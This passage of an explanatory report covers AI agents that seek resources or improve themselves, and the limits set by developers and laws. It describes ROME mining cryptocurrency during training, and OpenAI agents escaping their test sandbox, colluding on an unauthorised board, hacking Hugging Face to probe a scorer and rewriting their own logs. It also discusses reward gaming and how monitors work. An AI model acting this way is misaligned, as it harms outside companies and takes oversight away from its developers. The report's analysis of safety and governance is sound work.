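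The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two conflicting explanations. An agent takes an instrumental action because it expects the action to help, whereas a side effect happens without serving the goal. The exact wording may not mean much, however, because a program for detecting AI-written text flagged this part of the paper, according to the LessWrong discussion. The flag doesn't show that the account is false, since such programs make mistakes and a language model can help to write up real events.

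A learned habit would explain the mining without assuming that ROME expected to benefit from it. Language models learn from public text about servers, some of which describes mining. ROME's developers also collected command-line sessions from programmers' forums. A model could therefore continue a session with commands that often appear in similar texts, even if they are irrelevant to the task. Live Science likewise suggests that the idea of mining may have come from training data.

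Reinforcement learning would not necessarily remove such a habit. Suppose an agent passes 25% of its tasks and occasionally takes a step that does not affect the result. Of 1,000 attempts that include the step, about 250 pass and 750 fail. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. A training rule that compares each reward with this average strengthens the step by 0.75 units in each successful attempt and weakens it by 0.25 units in each failed one. Each effect totals 187.5 units, so they cancel and the habit stays as common as it was, on average. Chance could make it more common for a while, and only a penalty for the step or a lower success rate in attempts that include it would steadily reduce it.

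A plan and a habit should also leave different traces:

| | A plan to get resources | A learned habit | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | When money or computing power would help | When the session resembles text about mining | At irregular intervals, in several runs |
| What the agent does next | Uses what it has gained | Continues the task or drifts further away | No use of any proceeds |
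| What its reasoning contains | An expected benefit | No purpose, or a confused one | No reasoning published |

On this evidence, habit is a better explanation than a plan, mainly because nobody has identified anything the agent could have planned to gain. The remote connection and the attempts to reach internal machines are harder to explain as habit, although text about attacks on servers often describes them together with mining. The agent could also have lost track of its task and invented another goal for which money was useful, as a LessWrong commenter suggested. But it is possible to think of a goal that fits almost any behaviour, so this explanation needs evidence of the goal from the agent's own records.

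The team could test the two explanations by restarting the agent from just before the mining began and, in some runs, giving it ample computing power or a task that more computing power could not help with. An agent that mined as part of a plan should then mine less often, while one that mined out of habit should continue as long as the preceding text stayed much the same.

If the mining was a habit, ROME is poor evidence that AI agents pursue resources for their own ends. The hyper-parasites in Tierra had no plan either, but capturing processor time helped them reproduce, whereas ROME's mining brought it no known advantage. The agent in RSIGym that found uncharged credentials is better evidence, because free access to other models could have helped with its research.

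An agent acting out of habit can still do as much damage as one following a plan. Its behavior may also be harder to predict, because the habit can appear in tasks where the agent would have no reason to seek anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident in July 2026 is a clearer case of agents pursuing something useful to them. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack other software. According to Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, OpenAI combined an unreleased model with a coding harness, and developers running such a test use a model without the usual safeguards against hacking. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

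METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

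Knowledge of the scorer can help an agent get a better score, so the attack fits the argument from instrumental goals more closely than the mining does. But that knowledge is a resource only for an agent under evaluation, so the incident is better evidence of what agents will do for a score than of a general desire for money or computing power. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that game their rewards, groups the incident with other misconduct by agents trained with reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, Anthropic undid part of a model's training after agents began to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned.

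That example also shows that a plan and a habit can be hard to tell apart. An agent may have learned during training that attention to graders is rewarded, and then seek information about them even when that information is of no use. METR based its judgement about the agents' motives at Hugging Face on much fuller records than Alibaba's team published, but that judgement too is an inference from what the agents wrote and did.

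Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that engineers should examine the harness before looking for an explanation in the model's aims. He criticises a design that let agents rewrite the record of their own actions, and asks why ordinary network monitoring did not raise the alarm. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In Alibaba's case, a conventional firewall detected the traffic, but its alerts could not show that an agent was the cause.

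## Limits set by developers and governments

The mining at Alibaba and the attack on Hugging Face both happened while a developer was training or testing a model, before any customer could use it. AI companies wrote many of their safety rules to apply when a model is released. Rules on self-improvement have to apply earlier, because a company can use a model it never releases to build the next one.

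### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary policy that names a level of research ability at which the company will take extra precautions. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April.

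| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | "High": the model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | None | The company has used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Upper level | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles in speed | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
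| What must follow | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | A public risk report, close logging of AI development, and delay only if Anthropic leads | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use, and stronger protection of the weights |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

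Tripling the speed of AI progress would meet Anthropic's threshold as long as automation had plausibly caused the change, but it would not meet OpenAI's test of speed. It would probably meet Google DeepMind's lower level, though the definition of that level uses the word "substantially" without giving a number.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year, a doubled year multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). This is much harder to reach than doubling researchers' output, since twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

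Tests based on the speed of progress can also trigger too late. OpenAI's test requires several months of fast progress, and Google DeepMind's refers to acceleration that has already happened, so either company could rely on a model for some time before noticing that it had passed the threshold. Anthropic's test also counts a doubling that the company expects. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its real ones to get a warning before its next full assessment.

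In March 2025 Anthropic separated the threshold for fully automating entry-level research from the one for a dramatic acceleration. The current policy no longer has the earlier, entry-level threshold, although Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Claude led 26% of AI research in August 2026, which is well short of replacing the whole staff but would at least have raised the question of whether it had reached the entry-level threshold.

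The consequences of crossing a threshold differ more than the thresholds do. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before it releases a model that crosses a threshold or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. It does not require a safety case for further development. Using an agent to design the next model would therefore require a safety case, but training the agent itself with reinforcement learning would not. ROME's team reported the mining during this kind of training.

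According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The company now promises to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If its argument for going ahead rests largely on rivals posing the same risks, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some board members.

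The other two policies also depend partly on what rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if another company had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may accept weaker protection for a model's weights if other developers protect similar models to the same level. All three companies could therefore loosen their limits during a race, when those limits would matter most.

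None of the policies has a threshold for obtaining money or computing power. OpenAI comes closest by considering whether models try to copy themselves or prevent shutdown, but Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes this as a "research" category, separate from the risks that OpenAI grades as High or Critical.

A clear threshold can still be hard to apply. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to explain why the model responsible did not count as Critical for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Self-improvement leaves more room for such disputes because no single event marks when research becomes automatic.

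### A safety case before training continues

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, traditionally to justify deploying a system in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing a model.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what they would cover.

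**Alignment training.** The developer would have to show that training does not reward specification gaming. AI agents and people would check the training tasks for flaws, and the scoring would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The developer would also track whether the model recognises tests, and set levels of recognition that would block the run. The programs that grade the model must not see its written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions. Ofria's test had a similar effect, favouring organisms that looked slow only while he was testing them.

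Versions of the model from the training run would attack the sandbox, the surrounding network and every service the model can reach, so that engineers could close any gaps in containment that the attacks exposed.

**Monitoring.** The developer would store records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them, which would meet Haldar's objection that OpenAI's agents had been able to rewrite their own records. A live monitor would look for misaligned actions and alert a person on call. If nobody confirmed an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

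A monitor that misses few harmful actions tends to raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a million actions are harmful, and the monitor catches them all but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. It then raises about 1,010 alerts, only 10 of them real. OpenAI has automated investigators examine alerts before people do. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system therefore depends heavily on how well the automated investigators separate real alerts from false ones.

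Under another guideline, IT之家 reports, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers. Otherwise, a fault in the model could pass to its successor through the data, and deleting the first model would not remove the fault from the successor.

Several senior managers at the company that wants the model, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The company's managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

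The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Training this way would have blocked a connection like the one ROME's team found, and an agent without internet access also cannot rent a server.

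Critics have mostly doubted whether the plan is enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether it would suffice, but thought full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving, thinks the main problem is the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he believes AI laboratories need redundant protections like those of a nuclear plant, and that new rules alone will not provide them.

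Safety cases may also be hard to trust if AI systems help to write them. Anthropic warns in its policy that models above its research threshold might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore calls for a very high standard of proof, but people would still need some evidence which models had not produced and could not have altered.

Outside assessors could supply part of this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and test four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The arrangement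 falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing that proposed red lines for AI. It has no legal force, but its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes making new systems of similar or greater ability. Another is that no AI system should unduly increase its power and influence. This second red line comes closest to covering systems that obtain their own computing power.

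The developers of AIDE² approved its eight-day run, but the program selected which seven of its 99 rewrites to keep. The run complied with the red line if approving the run as a whole is enough, but not if each lasting change needs approval. Approving each change would have taken little work here, because a person could have read the seven rewrites in a day or two. It would take much more work in a search that keeps thousands of small changes.

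Automatic software updates seem to break the rule too. An AI application that updates overnight replaces itself with a better version without asking its user at the time. Few people would want to ban this, because the company's engineers wrote and tested the update. A sensible rule would depend on who made the change rather than who installed it. But if an AI agent wrote the update and it was released automatically after passing tests, the only human approval might be a setting that somebody switched on months before.

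The red line clearly covers a model that writes its successor's code, since the successor is a new system of similar or greater ability. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and people review it and decide whether to train the next model. This complies with the red line's wording, but whether it serves the red line's purpose depends on how well the reviewers understand what they approve. Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

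Read literally, the words "be able to" also mean that the open Llama and Qwen models Pan and colleagues tested crossed the line as soon as they could copy themselves when told to. A rule about actions rather than abilities would be more practical, though nobody could enforce it on every computer that holds a copy of the weights.

The red line would be easier to apply if an approval had to state which parts of the system may change, how much computing the search may use, when it ends and who can stop it. RSIGym's permissions and budgets already cover much of this. After the search, a person would give a second approval before the result replaced the working system, which would preserve human control without requiring someone to watch the whole search.

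OpenAI has since taken a position close to the red line. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. This leaves open how much of the work AI systems may do before the process counts as fully autonomous.

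### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and New York mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their procedures and report serious incidents. They do not require anyone's approval before a system improves itself.

| Rule | Status | Self-improvement | Obtaining resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Covered by a general duty to assess systemic risks | Covered by the same duty |
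| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Named as a possible source of loss of control | Named only as power-seeking |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | Covered if a model used internally could evade oversight | No specific rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| US plan for identity checks on cloud customers | Proposed in 2024 | Not covered | Covers foreign customers |

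The EU code addresses these systems most directly. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risk that people lose control of a model, and it lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems among the possible causes. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This can make a company's promises enforceable, but only those in the document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) also separates its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets the law, from its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond it. A company could therefore weaken a voluntary threshold for self-improvement without necessarily breaking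 the law.

Legal coverage of internal use is also partial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's procedures to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The procedures might not cover an improvement loop that stays inside the company and does not appear to evade monitoring.

Legal thresholds based on training computation leave out smaller systems. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so a model like ROME, with 3 billion active weights, would have to train on about 5,600 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Rewriting an agent's harness does not add to the operations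 counted under either rule, however much it improves the agent.

Identity checks could make it harder for an agent to rent computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. The check would apply to the account holder, so an agent using its owner's verified account would pass, and an American owner would not need to be checked. The proposal would be more useful against an agent with no owner. The models in RepliBench had trouble with identity checks, and the agent in Alby's experiment depended on sellers that did not ask for identification.

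### The cost of limits and the problem of checking them

Agents at two developers have attacked outside systems or misused hardware during training or testing, which neither developer had planned for. These incidents are the best argument for stricter limits before release. Such limits don't need to wait for proof that a model is deliberately seeking resources, because containment also protects against harmful behavior that isn't deliberate.

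Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new security standards significantly delayed frontier research, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Many projects had to wait for engineers to upgrade their environments. OpenAI put safety and alignment work first in the queue, so the restrictions had evidently delayed some of the research meant to make models safer. The extra computing seems small compared with the possible damage, but the effect of the delays is harder to measure.

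Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses alone, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reason to apply limits to every company rather than to weaken them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's proposal for private assessors and points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government could do the work faster and more independently. It also considers liability for severe harm essential, because there would otherwise be few consequences for breaching the other duties.

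Shared limits are useful only if outsiders can check them. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk argues that the company's policy still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Companies could at least announce large training runs in advance. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that they disclose the dates and the expected computing and capabilities to the public or to trusted partners. An inspector could compare such an announcement with a data centre's chip use. A search that rewrites a harness would be much harder to spot, because it looks like ordinary use of a model.

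OpenAI's latest proposal also overlooks improvements made outside the model. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it computed the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot confirm them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also miss the gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changed only the harness and left its model's perplexity unchanged.
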